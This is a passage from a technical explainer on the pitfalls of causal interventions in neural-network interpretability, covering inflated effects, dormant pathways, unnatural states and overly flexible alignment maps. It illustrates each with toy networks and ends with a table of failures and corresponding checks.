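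This counterexample fails once we rescale the shortened vector to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, because the output is then 5. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection, though they expect it to strengthen it. The direction (1, 1, 0) also passes the rescaled test, because the output depends on only one direction, (0, 2, 1), and removing the ignored part from either vector leaves that direction. The small network therefore can't show whether the test separates real signals from dormant ones.

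The objections to the experiments are stronger. The learned MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find the variable. They point out that lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50 percent without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size could together change an answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer.

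Wu and colleagues repeated the search and agreed that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree about what it would mean if a swap did work through such a route. Wu and colleagues would treat it as evidence of hidden causal structure. That seems reasonable if the question is what the network could do in some state, but an effect that appears only after the swap is not evidence that the network uses a feature on ordinary inputs.

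### States that no input produces

In the three-unit network, the swap along (1, 1, 0) sets the second unit to 2, although every input sets it to 0. The inflated swap in the two-number network also creates a state that no input produces. It turns (−0.5, −2) into (2.74, 0), but with real inputs the second coordinate is always 2 or −2 and the first never exceeds 1.5.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often take states outside a network's natural distribution. It gives synthetic examples in which such a state activates a hidden pathway but still produces the output the researcher predicted.

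An unnatural state can be harmless. Copying only the first toy coordinate gives the unnatural state (1.5, −2), but the network ignores the second coordinate, so the output is unaffected by the mismatch. The same state would give a misleading result in a slightly different network. Suppose the network also adds the absolute value of the product of the two coordinates to its output whenever that product is negative. The product is positive for all four inputs, so this rule normally does nothing. In the state (1.5, −2), the product is −3, and the output becomes 4.5 instead of 1.5.

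Checking that each coordinate stays within its usual range wouldn't detect this, since 1.5 and −2 both occur naturally. Checking the size of the edit wouldn't detect it either, because a swap along one direction never moves the state further than copying the whole state does.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained models to test whether they could be detected. Trained interventions exploited these pathways when they were easier to use than the normal route. Projecting the edited states back towards the natural ones only partly detected pathways hidden in unusual combinations of normal values, and for one model and task it didn't detect them at all. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that an intervention worked through the normal route.

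### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS can only rotate the state. A more general method could use any invertible function, called an alignment map, to convert the state into new coordinates and back. It could then find variables that the network represents nonlinearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

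1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption means that each state identifies its input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table, giving each state the values that the algorithm's variables would have on that input. After a swap, the inverse map only has to return a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption ensures that such a state exists.

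The toy network shows how this can go wrong. Consider an algorithm that first computes p = c × u and then answers p × u. Since u² = 1, its answer is always c, the same as the network's, but the network never computes c × u. A lookup table can still label its states with p and u:

| State | p | u | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 2) | +1 | +1 | + |
| (0.5, 2) | −1 | −1 | + |
| (−0.5, −2) | −1 | +1 | − |
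| (−1.5, −2) | +1 | −1 | − |

Suppose the base is (1.5, 2) and the source is (0.5, 2). Swapping p gives p = −1 with u = +1, so the inverse map returns (−0.5, −2). The network outputs "−", as the algorithm predicts. The output matches the prediction for all 16 combinations of base and source, so the false algorithm has an IIA of 100 percent.

No rotation can do this. For the same pair, swapping along one direction lowers the output from 1.5 to no lower than 0.5, and copying the whole state also gives 0.5. The answer stays "+" in both cases.

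Sutter and colleagues also found such maps by training. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences with the right name. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the two names appear. With a nonlinear map built from an eight-layer reversible network, IIA was close to 100 percent throughout the training of the largest model. It was also near-perfect in randomly initialised models of every size, which couldn't do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

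An important control is therefore to train the same kind of map, with the same data and effort, on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the map works about as well there, its score on the trained network is little evidence of what that network learned. A low score on the copy doesn't prove that the trained network uses the proposed variable, because the control doesn't test whether a particular site produces an effect of the size measured.

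### Does restricting the map to linear functions help?

A linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Linear maps also gave more plausible results in the experiments of Sutter and colleagues. On the names task, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100 percent only in the fully trained model. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, linear maps did worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while nonlinear maps did well at all three. A linear map can therefore show where a variable becomes harder to change, which a very flexible map hides.

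The restriction is still an assumption about how networks represent information. If a network represents a variable nonlinearly, a linear map may miss it, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map when there is independent reason to expect a linear representation. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow, a choice researchers also face with probes.

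Using a linear map also doesn't prevent inflated effects or dormant pathways, since both can arise from a single direction. Sutter and colleagues found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, and suggest that these maps may partly learn the task themselves. Arora and colleagues reported that DAS, which is linear, finds some effect even in newly initialised models. A linear map is a sensible starting point, but it needs the same controls.

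Testing on new content is another useful control. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed to generalise, with low IIA. The earlier near-perfect scores came from test sentences that could reuse names from training, so testing on new sentences alone was not strict enough.

### Matching failures to checks

The table includes two failures from earlier sections, incomplete removal and redundant copies, because they can make a feature that the network uses look unused.

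| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated learned effect | Part of the state changes the output more than the whole state does | Divide by the whole-state effect at the same site, and retrain with a loss aimed at that effect |
| Dormant pathway | A learned direction works where copying the whole component does nothing | Remove the part of the direction that later weights ignore, and see whether the effect collapses |
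| Changed attention | The effect depends on other positions attending more to the edited one | Freeze attention at its values on the base input |
| Unnatural state | The edited state has values, or combinations of values, that no input produces | Compare it with natural states, checking combinations as well as single coordinates |
| Alignment map that is too flexible | IIA is high even if the network can't do the task | Train the same map on a randomly initialised copy |
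| Memorised training content | IIA is high on familiar names or facts and low on new ones | Use different names or facts for training and testing |
| Incomplete removal | Removing a direction has no effect, but a new probe can still read the property | Fit the new probe to the edited states |
| Redundant copies | Removing any one component has little effect | Remove several together, and compare with random groups of the same size |
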